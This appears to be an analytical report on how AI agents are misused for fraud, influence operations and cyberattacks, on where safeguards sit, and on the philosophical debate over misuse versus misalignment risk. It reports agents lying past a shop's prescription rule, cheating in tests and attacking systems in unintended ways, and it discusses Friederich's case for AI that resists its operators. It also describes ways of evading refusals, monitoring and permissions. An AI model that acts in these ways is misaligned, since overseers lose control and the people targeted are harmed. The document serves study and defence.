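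North Korean workers who take remote jobs under false identities have used language models to write their résumés and to sound convincing in interviews. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes other operations in which suspected North Korean attackers posed as recruiters, using AI-generated photographs, to get into cryptocurrency companies. People seem to have directed these schemes and used AI to make the deception more believable.

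The ARTEX records that Amazon captured show a closer link between agents and fraud. The Vanguard USA reports that one campaign used live deepfakes (faked video of a person) against identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. An identity check accepts or rejects the applicant at once, so this kind of fraud gives quick results, more like a computer break-in than a long confidence trick. Agents may spread first to frauds of this kind.

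The phone experiments suggest that ability is not the main obstacle to simpler frauds, since most of the agents completed most of their tasks up to the final step. But those tests measured whether an agent could prepare and send a deceptive message, not whether anyone would believe it, and a real fraud makes money only if someone does.

### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to change public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Such operations need large numbers of posts and accounts, and they lose almost nothing when a single post fails. The Cairn campaign also depended on many attempts that could each fail with little loss, but the success of an influence operation is much harder to observe.

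Google's analysts are highly confident that the people running these operations now use language models routinely. In August 2026, the analysts investigated a platform built to automate whole campaigns about regional politics in Europe and the Middle East, according to Help Net Security. It instructed models to imitate local writing styles and make images look like ordinary phone photos.

A separate contractor was building a system to run more than 100,000 accounts. Models would make each account look like a real person's before it began to post. The contractor planned to sell the system to its own government and to foreign clients. In future, a few people could run false accounts that once required a large team.

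The number of accounts measures how much the contractor hoped to publish, not how many people it would persuade, and the system was still under construction. An operator can count posts, views and replies, but these don't show whether anyone changed their mind. An agent told to maximise them might have its own accounts reply to one another. Influence operations are therefore easy to automate but hard to direct towards the result the operator wants.

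### Biology

Biological weapons are at the other extreme, because the work is physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial is better evidence about skill than anything in the record of computer attacks, because it compared people who had AI with similar people who didn't. Nobody knows what the hacker in the OALABS case would have managed alone. But a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest benefit, particularly if most novices fail with or without help. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and agents have improved greatly since those models came out.

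Some obstacles would remain even with a much better model. An agent attacking websites can make thousands of attempts, see each result within seconds and correct itself. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out each step by hand, often waits days for a result, and may not recognise what went wrong. Materials cost money, and buying them can attract attention. The Cairn campaign was worthwhile because the agent could fail often with little loss. Laboratory work mostly lacks this advantage, unless the operator has access to equipment that an agent can run.

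## Where misuse can be stopped

Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to send false invoices to a thousand companies. The model may refuse. The provider that runs the model may notice the scheme and close the account. In a finished product, the scaffold may prevent mass email. If the agent sends the invoices, the email service may block them, and an accounts clerk may ring the supposed supplier before paying. The safeguards the fraudster faces depend on how they got access to the model.

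| Safeguard | Finished product | Programming interface, own scaffold | Stolen access to a hosted model | Open-weight model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's refusals | Present | Present | Present | Operator can train them away |
| Provider's account checks | Present | Present | Cover the victim, not the thief | None |
| Provider's monitoring | Present | Present | Present, but under the victim's name | None |
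| Scaffold's permissions and approvals | Present if the company includes them | Operator can leave them out | Thief can leave them out, unless the account is for a product | Operator can leave them out |
| Checks by services the agent contacts | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Target's own defences | Present | Present | Present | Present |

"Present" means that a safeguard can apply, but any safeguard can fail. Permission rules restrain a product's users, but an operator who writes the scaffold can leave those rules out. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately also avoids the provider's checks, so only the services and the targets can stop them.

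### What the provider can do

A hosted model keeps its harmlessness training no matter what scaffold the operator writes, though many models refuse less often when they have tools. The provider can add filters, often smaller models that screen requests and answers for signs of harm. It can also ask new customers for payment details or proof of identity and monitor how they use the model.

Monitoring can catch misuse that refusal misses, for example when an operator splits a job among several agents. The provider can compare requests made over several days or from several accounts, so it has a better chance of working out their purpose.

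Providers have caught real attackers this way. Anthropic itself detected the 2025 espionage campaign, although a small number of the break-ins succeeded. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes two groups that used Gemini to research victims. One compiled information on people in Pakistan, and the other collected email addresses and account details for a campaign of deceptive messages aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google disabled the assets associated with both groups.

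Google caught another group, linked to China, at an earlier stage. The group was using Gemini to design a scaffold for automated attacks and was still trying to build it when Google intervened, according to Help Net Security. A provider that monitors requests may therefore be able to stop an attack system before it has any victims.

But a provider can monitor only its own models. A different China-linked group switched between Claude, Gemini and Codex, so each company may have had only part of the record. The PaperCut attacker used OpenAI's scaffold with a DeepSeek model, so none of that work went through OpenAI's filters. We also know about monitoring mostly from cases that providers caught and chose to publish, so we can't tell what share of attackers they miss.

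### The trade in stolen model access

Closing an account does little to stop an attacker who can use someone else's. Researchers call the theft of model access LLMjacking, and in 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in finance, retail, technology and transport. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day and that the largest bills were about $1 million.

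Often one group breaks into companies and steals their access keys, and another pools the keys and sells subscriptions. One such service charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost between $100 and $250. Google's researchers think the service could profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

A supplier to this service made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. That would have paid for about 200 campaigns the size of the Cairn hacker's, which used an estimated $5,000 worth of tokens in total.

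Google considers the cost of the best models and of computing power one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Theft removes much of that cost and hides the user's identity. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the operators of the agent captured by Symantec's decoy gained anonymity this way and avoided bans.

Account checks are of little use against an attacker with a stolen key, because the account belongs to a real customer who has already passed them. Monitoring can still work, since the provider and the victim can both see a sudden rise in use and either can cancel the key. How long this takes varies a lot. In one case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of calls in about 24 hours before someone revoked the stolen credentials. In another, an attacker used a key stolen from METR for about three weeks and consumed roughly $600,000 in credits, according to Biometric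 Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

Cancelling keys disrupts the trade. The $60 service announced several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins. But the market has kept growing. Google saw more buyers and more sellers of AI accounts during 2026, and the average advertised price more than doubled, so demand probably grew faster than supply, although accounts may also have become more valuable as the models improved. Nobody has published how many of the buyers are attackers and how many just want cheap help with their work.

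Companies can prevent some of this themselves. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim wasn't using the AI services until the intruder switched them on, so an alert for that change would have exposed the theft at once. A spending limit would cap both the loss and what a thief could do with the key.

### Restricting the strongest models

A provider can also decide who gets to use a model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, introduced in February 2026, lets security workers verify their identity to use its models for sensitive defensive work. Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview that April, offering it only to selected organisations that build or defend important software.

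Identity checks help when a defender and an attacker make the same request. A provider that has verified where a customer works has evidence from outside the conversation, so it can let the model help that customer more freely and keep stricter limits for everyone else.

The checks establish who someone is, but a verified person can still misuse the model, and a verified account is a more attractive target for thieves than an unverified one. Stricter rules also exclude some legitimate defenders. Proving what they do is easier for a large bank's security team than for a student or a volunteer who maintains free software, though the volunteer's software may be just as widely used.

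Restriction works best as a way to gain time. If open-weight models catch up during 2027, as the NCSC expects, attackers will then have a comparable model that no provider can withhold. Defenders benefit from that time only if they use it to find and fix flaws.

### Permissions and the case for least privilege

When a company controls the scaffold, it can limit what the agent does even if the model makes a bad decision. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers should rely on such limits instead of training agents to refuse. They want agents to follow the computer security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

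Li and Zhao argue that a model can learn to recognise harmful text, such as an insult or a recipe for poison, because the harm is in the content. But whether an action such as deleting an account does harm depends on whether the user allowed it, and on whether the command came from the user or from a web page the agent was reading. They say that the model has no reliable record of either.

They write the condition for staying within bounds as

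$$\operatorname{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

where $\operatorname{auth}(a)$ is the access that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the access the user granted. A separate program holds $A$ and checks each action before it happens. The program can allow the action, narrow it or pass it to a person. The usual test score, which counts only whether a model refused or complied, can't detect a breach of this condition. An agent that searches one folder and an agent that searches the whole account have both complied, but only the first may have stayed within $A$.

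Li and Zhao support the argument with results from three earlier studies. In one, researchers trained models to reject instructions planted by outsiders. One trained model deleted a user's account in a case where the original model refused, and it carried out 78% of attacks of that type. The trained models also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. In another study, leading models in ordinary use kept to the least access necessary from start to finish on fewer than 15% of requests, partly because broad tools often need fewer details than narrow ones. A model can search a whole account, for example, without working out which folder it needs.

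This is a good reason to put external limits on honest users' agents. Summer Yue's agent could not have deleted her email if it had only had permission to read messages and suggest changes. The theft of METR's key also supports such limits. The attacker got the key by asking an exposed agent for it, and the agent evidently had access to a secret it had no need to reveal.

The case is much weaker for malicious operators, because the operator decides what $A$ contains. The shop owner might let her agent read forty shops' public websites and edit one spreadsheet, while a data thief could grant an agent every power the scaffold has.

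| Proposed action | Shop owner's agent | Data thief's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read a shop's price page | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email the shop | Blocked | Allowed |
| Log in with a stolen password | Blocked | Allowed |

The thief's agent never exceeds its authority, and it passes the check on the source of the instruction because the operator gave it. Li and Zhao's definition of a safe action rules out obeying "a malicious request", but the program they propose compares actions with the authority the agent was granted and the source of the instruction. Neither comparison shows that the operator means harm.

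Li and Zhao's claim that safety in action can't be trained into a model also seems too strong for misuse. The training they criticise was meant to stop outsiders from hijacking an agent, not to make a model refuse its own operator. In the AgentHarm tests, the requests were plainly harmful, such as the order for a fake passport, and some models refused most of them. Li and Zhao suggest that a good external check is a reason to remove defences from the model, but they leave open which kinds of safety still belong there. If a provider removed harmlessness training too, an operator with their own scaffold would face one fewer safeguard.

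Least privilege restrains a malicious person when someone else controls what the agent can access. Suppose a hospital clerk wants a neighbour's medical record. If the hospital gives the clerk's agent access only to the records of patients in the clerk's care, the request fails even if the model tries to comply. The same applies to a dishonest employee, or to a customer who tries to use a company's agent for fraud.

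Writing a good grant is hard even for honest users. Li and Zhao list several unsolved problems, including how to express the limits of an open-ended task and how to pass those limits on when one agent starts others. A narrow grant also removes some of the convenience of stating a goal in a sentence, because the operator has to know in advance which tools and files the job needs. Asking a person to approve anything outside the grant helps, but a person who gets hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

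The rules also need protection. Help Net Security describes suspected North Korean attackers who broke into cryptocurrency companies and changed Claude Code's settings so that starting the program installed a backdoor, a hidden way into the computer. A company that relies on its scaffold's settings has to keep them where neither the agent nor an intruder can easily change them.

### Services and targets

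Email companies, banks, shops and social networks can stop an agent without knowing which model it uses, because they deal with its actions. They can limit how many messages an account sends, delay an unusual payment or ask for proof of identity. They are therefore especially important against privately run models.

There is little systematic evidence on how well these checks work, and the known cases are mostly failures. One agent lied to get past a shop's prescription rule, another passed a website's test for automated visitors, and attackers have used faked video against identity checks. Many services built their checks to tell a person from a simple program, and agents make that distinction less useful. The published cases probably make the checks look worse than they are, because successes, such as a bank blocking a payment, rarely get reported.

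Model providers can mark the images their tools generate so that other services can detect them. The fake recruiters who approached cryptocurrency companies used profile photographs with SynthID, an invisible mark that Google's tools add to images they generate. Investigators used the mark to confirm that the photographs were AI-generated, and a recruitment site could in principle run the same check when someone opens an account. An image without the mark may still be fake, since many image generators don't use it.

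The target's own defences apply to every attacker. Good security practice also works against most current agents, if the NCSC is right. Google found that attack scaffolds give up stealth for speed. They leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch, though Google expects them to become stealthier.

Speed is harder to defend against. The PaperCut attacker started work four days after the makers released a fix, and exploit_agent was built to turn updates into attacks automatically. An organisation that installs updates monthly could once expect most attackers to be slow as well. It now has to install them within days, or find some other protection until it can.

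Governments can help by finding flaws before attackers do. A US executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry for this purpose (CGTN, 2026). Participation is voluntary. Such a body is most useful if its fixes also reach small organisations, which often have no one assigned to install them.

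### Do safety tests include scaffolds?

A provider has to know what its model can do in an agent before it can choose safeguards. Many published safety tests don't measure this, because they only put written questions to a model on its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of TrustLLM, a widely cited test. Its creators called it a comprehensive study of trustworthiness and mentioned that tools raise new concerns, but they gave no general warning that the results might not apply to agents.

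The leading developers' safety frameworks, company policies that link a model's dangerous abilities to the protections it needs, are better in this respect. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company tests for dangerous abilities with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, testers likewise consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding and further training.

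The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, companies that sign agree to test a model with scaffolds and tools like those it will have in use. They also agree to get as much out of the model in testing as people who want to misuse it realistically could.

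These requirements are sensible but difficult to meet. Because no scaffold is best for every model, a developer that tries only one may greatly underestimate what its model can do. Someone may also publish a better scaffold after the model's release, so the developer would have to repeat the tests from time to time to keep the results accurate.

The requirements also concern what developers test, and don't control the scaffolds that other people write. The code's duties fall on companies that provide models, so someone who writes a separate program such as Cairn or ARTEX has none, and neither does a criminal who modifies such a program.

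### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

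The controls cover models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so they are relevant to misuse. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces wording in which the companies also agree to make sure their models don't hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". That wording fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face better than it fits an operator who intends a break-in. The commitments are about the companies' own models, and the published wording has no separate provision for scaffolds that outsiders write.

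The accord doesn't require auditors to test a company's models in several scaffolds, though an auditor could choose to. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories agreed on neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. So two companies could both pass their audits after very different tests. The accord also creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

The US government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models, linked to the June executive order. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government had not published the framework. In September, policy advocates sent Trump a letter asking for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework remained private, outsiders could not check whether its reviews included agents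 in realistic scaffolds.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 deals with misuse more directly. The full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They agreed to work on common methods for evaluating the most capable models, with particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to share information about serious cyber incidents. This could help against attackers who split their work among several providers, if the companies share enough detail to connect the accounts.

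The text doesn't mention scaffolds, but a government could use its principle that everyone involved in AI is responsible according to their role as a basis for rules on people who publish attack scaffolds. Any such rules would have to distinguish attack scaffolds from tools built for legitimate testing, such as ARTEX.

The developers who signed also acknowledged that people who remove safeguards from open-weight models pose a risk, and that it is important to address this without losing the benefits of open models for research, but they did not commit to a particular way of doing so. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the statement, but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. The French safety group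 CeSIA also thought the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

Its membership may limit it even more. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. DeepSeek, whose models the FBI found in many of the ARTEX attacks, is not on the list either. The developers who did sign promised to have ways of shutting down models, but only for operations they control, which excludes copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded and run privately.

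## Does easier direction make AI more dangerous overall?

Making agents easier to direct will probably help some malicious operators do harm, because no safeguard stops all of them. It may also make people less likely to lose control of AI. Several philosophers have asked which effect is larger. They mostly consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent dictatorship.

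### Yum's argument from easy alignment

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, grants Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that language agents are easier to align than older kinds of AI, and draws a pessimistic conclusion from it. The argument has three premises:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with people's intentions.
2. If so, they also make it easier to align AI with intentions that are likely to harm humanity.
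3. If that is true, people become more likely to build harmful AI systems, and language agents will probably do more harm than good.

Supporters of language agents can hardly deny the first premise, because it is their own main claim, but other people can dispute it. In recent tests, agents usually understood what their operators wanted, but some cheated in more than half their runs. Plain-language goals have made agents much easier to instruct without making them all reliable.

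Yum illustrates the second premise with a person who uses an agent to write millions of fake news articles to mislead the public. The premise also covers people who are not villains. A teenager might cause harm out of mischief, a drunk person might give a reckless order, and a well-meaning volunteer might build an AI system for a political party without realising that its leaders are malicious.

An AI system can become easier to direct in general without becoming easier to direct toward harm, much as a car with a breath-test lock can be easier to drive without being easier to drive drunk. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models, where alignment training makes them better at following instructions and working out what a request leaves unsaid, but often also makes them refuse malicious users. Someone who runs an open-weight model, however, can remove the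 refusals and keep the skill at following instructions, so for that person a model that is easier to direct is also easier to direct toward harm.

The third premise contains two claims, that harmful systems become more likely and that the harm outweighs the benefit. One can accept the first claim and still think the benefits are larger. Email made fraud easier, for instance, but few people would conclude that it has done more harm than good.

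Yum makes a strong case that easier direction makes harmful systems more likely. Armies want autonomous weapons, some governments want to control their populations, and criminals want money. Even people who only want to defend themselves may build dangerous systems because they fear their rivals. AI that does what its operator wants is also more useful to everyone, including malicious people. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 fit this prediction.

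It is much harder to show that the harm outweighs the benefit, and Yum calls this part of the case speculative. Yum adds that we are justified in worrying unless we have compelling reasons to expect a net benefit. That is reasonable, but a bad outcome can justify worry without being probable.

### Why the harm might outweigh the benefit

Yum lists seven possible benefits of powerful, well-aligned AI, such as better cancer detection and wider access to education, and seven possible harms, including biological weapons, mass surveillance and cyberattacks. Yum then gives three reasons to expect the harms to outweigh the benefits.

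Some harms are irreversible. A single biological weapon could end humanity, and no medical tool can guarantee its survival. Yum borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. An effective ban would have required drastic measures, such as closing every university physics department, and humanity might have destroyed itself through malice or carelessness. Yum thinks language agents could push us towards a similar situation.

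The analogy with easy nuclear weapons fits some harms better than others. Agents have made computer break-ins easy, but victims usually recover. Making a biological weapon, which could do permanent damage, is still much harder. The analogy would become much stronger if agents could run a laboratory, or if a cyberattack could do lasting damage on a national scale.

Bad actors also face fewer constraints. The makers of a diagnostic tool have to test it and get it approved, while a criminal can use a harmful system immediately. The PaperCut attacker, for example, attacked before many organisations had installed the fix. But legitimate organisations have advantages too, including more money and, for some defenders, access to models that the public can't use.

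Finally, Yum argues that causing harm is easier than creating a lasting benefit. Once someone has developed a new biological weapon, it is very hard to restore the earlier level of safety, whereas diagnostic AI needs constant work to keep up with new forms of disease. This is true in many cases, but some benefits do last. Smallpox has not returned since its eradication, and a good fix for a software flaw keeps protecting every system that has it.

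### Yum's answers to four objections

Yum rejects the objection that we could let only responsible people use language agents, because algorithms are hard to keep secret, hackers steal software, and nobody can reliably pick out people who will stay trustworthy. The trade in stolen model access and the spread of open-weight models have largely confirmed this.

Developers could instead build models that refuse harmful requests. Yum doubts that they can make refusals impossible to remove, and cites a journalist who got a convincing deceptive message from ChatGPT after it had refused to write a phishing email. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that refusals can be bypassed because training models to be helpful, honest and harmless gives them only shallow habits, and attackers can exploit conflicts between those aims. But refusals that stop only some attackers still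 reduce the harm that Yum weighs against the benefits.

Another objection is that misaligned AI is already so dangerous that malicious use adds little. Yum answers that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, like a program meant to write Christmas carols that produced nonsense, but that a system that reliably carries out a malicious person's goals would nearly always be dangerous.

The last objection is that malicious people can already get AI to do much of what they want, so language agents would mainly help everyone else. Yum replies that agents help people who can't program, and that even powerful organisations struggle to make AI behave as intended in new situations. Readable plans could also embolden such organisations. One that wanted a biological weapon might hold back for fear that its AI would make a mistake, but reading the agent's plan might reassure it. Yum thinks this would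 be dangerous even if the reassurance were false.

The recorded attacks support this last objection more strongly than Yum acknowledges. Unreliable agents were already good enough for mass attacks, so more reliable ones would help those attackers less than they would help someone who gets only one chance, such as a person planning a coup.

Yum nevertheless says it would be too rash to avoid language agents entirely. This makes sense if the agents only make some kinds of harm more likely, but it is puzzling if they will probably do more harm than good. Yum recommends separate measures against dangerous people and dangerous AI systems, and wants researchers to consider the two risks together.

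### Kirk-Giannini's reply

Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that malicious use is a serious danger and that reducing one risk may increase the other. The disagreement is about how to weigh the two risks together. An alignment strategy improves safety if a safe outcome is more likely with it than without it. Kirk-Giannini takes "without it" to mean that AI research continues at its normal pace and nobody adopts an alignment strategy.

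Many of the benefits and harms Yum describes would also occur without language agents. Surveillance and cancer detection depend on advances in computer vision, which don't require solving the alignment problem. If the chance of mass surveillance were 60% without language agents and 62% with them, only the extra two percentage points would count against language agents.

Yum's comparison also leaves out catastrophes in which people lose control of AI. Kirk-Giannini considers this omission important, because preventing them is the main reason for favouring language agents. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) has a more complete list, covering catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power in a few people's hands.

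Kirk-Giannini adds that examples of comic failures will not reassure people who fear losing control of AI. Those people worry about advanced systems that competently pursue an unintended goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came nowhere near causing a catastrophe, but they are closer to that worry than to a comic failure like the garbled Christmas carol, because their behaviour was both unintended and skilled.

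Kirk-Giannini shows only that Yum needs a further argument that language agents increase the expected harm from misuse by more than they reduce the expected harm from misalignment. This does not show that language agents make the world safer.

### Comparing the two risks

Kirk-Giannini gives no figures, but the test is easy to write down. Let $\Delta m$ be the fall in the probability of a misalignment catastrophe, $\Delta u$ the rise in the probability of a misuse catastrophe, and $L_m$ and $L_u$ how bad each would be. Language agents reduce the expected loss if

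$$\Delta m \times L_m > \Delta u \times L_u$$

If a misalignment catastrophe and a misuse catastrophe would be equally bad, only their probabilities matter. For example, if language agents cut the risk from misalignment from 10% to 1%, they would make AI more dangerous overall only if they raised the risk from misuse by more than 9 percentage points.

The 10% comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 broke the route to catastrophe into steps and estimated the probability of each. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the four steps that follow the development of AGI. Each estimate assumes that the steps above it have happened. Power-seeking here means trying to gain control or resources that people didn't intend the system to have. The last two columns show the estimates if language agents reduce them by a large or a modest amount.

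| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI that may | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGI systems meet situations that cause them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | About 10% | About 0.05% | About 1.9% |

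Carlsmith's total is the product of the four estimates:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents should lower the total risk about tenfold, to roughly 1%. This estimate is their own judgement and matches neither of their examples, in which large reductions cut the risk about two-hundredfold and modest ones about fivefold. None of these numbers comes from an experiment.

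Kirk-Giannini's test also requires the difference between a world with language agents and one without, which the tenfold fall doesn't quite measure. The fall reflects both how safe Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents are and how likely they thought it was, in 2023, that people would adopt them. If they thought adoption was uncertain, the difference between the two worlds would be larger than the fall.

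Later developments suggest a smaller reduction in risk. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train the models inside agents, which has brought back some of the problems that written goals were supposed to avoid. Goldstein has also published a more doubtful view of alignment. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss several challenges to the hope that humanity will survive by aligning powerful AI, including the possibility that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours.

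Others think Carlsmith's starting figure is much too high. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines why sceptics reject arguments that misaligned AI would lead to the disempowerment of humanity. An agent could have somewhat bad goals without pursuing any of them to the point of taking over the world. If a sceptic puts the initial risk at 0.5%, a tenfold reduction would bring it to 0.05%, and a rise of 0.45 percentage points in misuse risk would cancel the gain.

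| Misalignment risk without language agents | With language agents | Rise in misuse risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 9.95 points |
| 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 10% | 1.9% | 8.1 points |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.45 points |

The threshold depends far more on the starting risk than on the exact size of the reduction. For someone who starts at 10%, the threshold is between 8 and 10 points whether the risk falls fivefold or two-hundredfold. If the risk falls tenfold, the threshold is 9 points for that person but only 0.45 points for someone who starts at 0.5%. So two people can agree about how much language agents help with alignment and still disagree about whether Yum is right.

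The losses may not be equal, either. If a typical misuse catastrophe were a tenth as bad as permanently losing control of AI, the sceptic's threshold would rise from 0.45 to 4.5 points. However, comparing only catastrophes leaves out ordinary fraud and computer break-ins, which make up most recorded misuse. These harms are much smaller but already common, so a full comparison should include them.

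Nobody has a good estimate of how much language agents raise the risk of a misuse catastrophe. Counting break-ins doesn't provide one, because breaking into a print server is too different from causing a pandemic. The calculation shows what each side needs to establish, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

### Friederich: power for whoever is in charge

Friederich (2023) raised a similar worry before Yum in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, focusing on people who already have power. A perfectly intent-aligned AGI would make its operators extremely powerful. They might use it as a weapon more versatile than a nuclear arsenal, or to set up a dictatorship that no opponent could overthrow. Or a dictator might hand so many decisions to the AGI that it ended up in control.

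Friederich thinks the danger would last as long as aligned AGI existed. Even if the first operators were kind, power might corrupt them or someone worse might replace them. Bostrom calls this kind of danger a state risk, because it comes from staying in a certain situation, and contrasts it with a transition risk, which comes from moving between situations. Friederich sees misalignment mainly as a transition risk that would nearly disappear once people learned how to align AGI.

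This difference changes the arithmetic, because a small yearly risk adds up. If aligned AI adds a misuse risk of $r$ each year, the total added risk after $t$ years is

$$1 - (1 - r)^t$$

If misuse added a risk of 0.1% a year, it would cancel the 9-point gain in about 94 years and the sceptic's 0.45-point gain in four and a half years. At 1% a year, it would cancel even the 9-point gain in less than ten years. But better defences could lower the yearly risk. Misalignment may also be a recurring danger, since developers keep training new models and have to align each one.

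Friederich considers several ways to limit the power of aligned AGI and finds none of them very promising. If several countries had AGI, they might limit one another's power, but they might also fight. A ban would be hard to define and enforce, and wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. A democracy could let only elected leaders use AGI, under strict rules, but the AGI would not resist a leader who broke them. Friederich compares such an AGI to an army that puts its leader's wishes above the law.

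Friederich tentatively proposes an alternative he calls symbiosis, in which AGI would serve human welfare and respect people's rights but resist anyone who tried to take control of it. He compares it with a university whose academic norms protect it from political pressure, and with a constitutional court. Such a system would not be intent-aligned, because it would sometimes refuse its own operators.

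A system with independent goals would protect people from a bad operator, but its mistakes would be harder to correct. It might resist a legitimate attempt to repair it as well as a takeover, and it would need some way to tell the two apart. Friederich acknowledges that its goals could be catastrophic. He thinks democracies should slow down and give researchers more time if misalignment is the larger risk. If the concentration of power is the larger risk, he thinks they should start regulating the companies now, because people who control AGI may never agree to give it up.

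Shlegeris's *Two different meanings of "misuse"* separates the worry that AI will let weak actors do harm they previously couldn't from the worry that powerful actors will use AI to tighten their control. The first is the danger in Bostrom's story of easy-to-make nuclear weapons, and the second is Friederich's main concern. Refusals can help against weak actors, but they help less against a government or company that legitimately owns the system, since it may be able to authorise the misuse and change the training.

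### Aligned with whom, and how far?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take both misalignment and misuse seriously but deny that reducing one must increase the other. They call the people whose goals the system serves the alignment target. If the target is one company's directors, the system may ignore everyone else's interests, and the directors can use it against other people. But the target could instead include everyone whose interests matter morally, so it doesn't follow from the meaning of "alignment" alone that aligned AI increases misuse.

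A target for AI that includes everyone is easier to define than to achieve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that human intentions and values don't give developers a single, unchanging target. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that even a system that began with an inclusive target would remain at risk, because someone with enough access could retrain it to serve a narrower one.

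Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out a dictator's long plan, which would reduce both dangers. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a system might instead follow orders well enough for one catastrophic attack and still be misaligned enough to escape control later. Similarly, though on a much smaller scale, the agents in many recorded attacks were useful to criminals even though they invented passwords or strayed from their instructions.

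They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. Suppose a city sets up an AI system to serve its mayor, who is honest but becomes corrupt two years later. A statically aligned system keeps the mayor's original goals, while a dynamically aligned one adopts the new ones and aids the corruption. But if the mayor's original goals rested on a mistake, only the dynamic system would accept the correction. Dynamic alignment therefore carries more risk of misuse but less risk of misalignment than static alignment.

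A language agent is closer to the dynamic kind, because its operator can change the goal by editing a sentence. This makes the agent easy to correct but also easy to redirect to another purpose. Training can give its underlying model some values that stay fixed whatever the operator writes, as harmlessness training tries to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment current training mostly produces.

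### Which techniques help with misuse?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then look at particular techniques and who can use them. They distinguish users, who can only send requests to a finished system, from designers, who can change the model. Someone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model is effectively a designer.

| Technique | What it does | How it could affect misuse |
|---|---|---|
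| Learning from feedback | Trains the model on ratings from people or another model | Makes it more useful to malicious users, and lets designers train in harmful aims |
| Representation engineering | Changes the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait | Lets designers push the trait in either direction |
| Robustness research | Keeps behaviour stable in unusual or hostile situations | Could make the model harder for outsiders to redirect |
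| AI control | Limits the harm a system can do even if it is working against its developers | Could restrain some misuse, especially with information about who uses the system |

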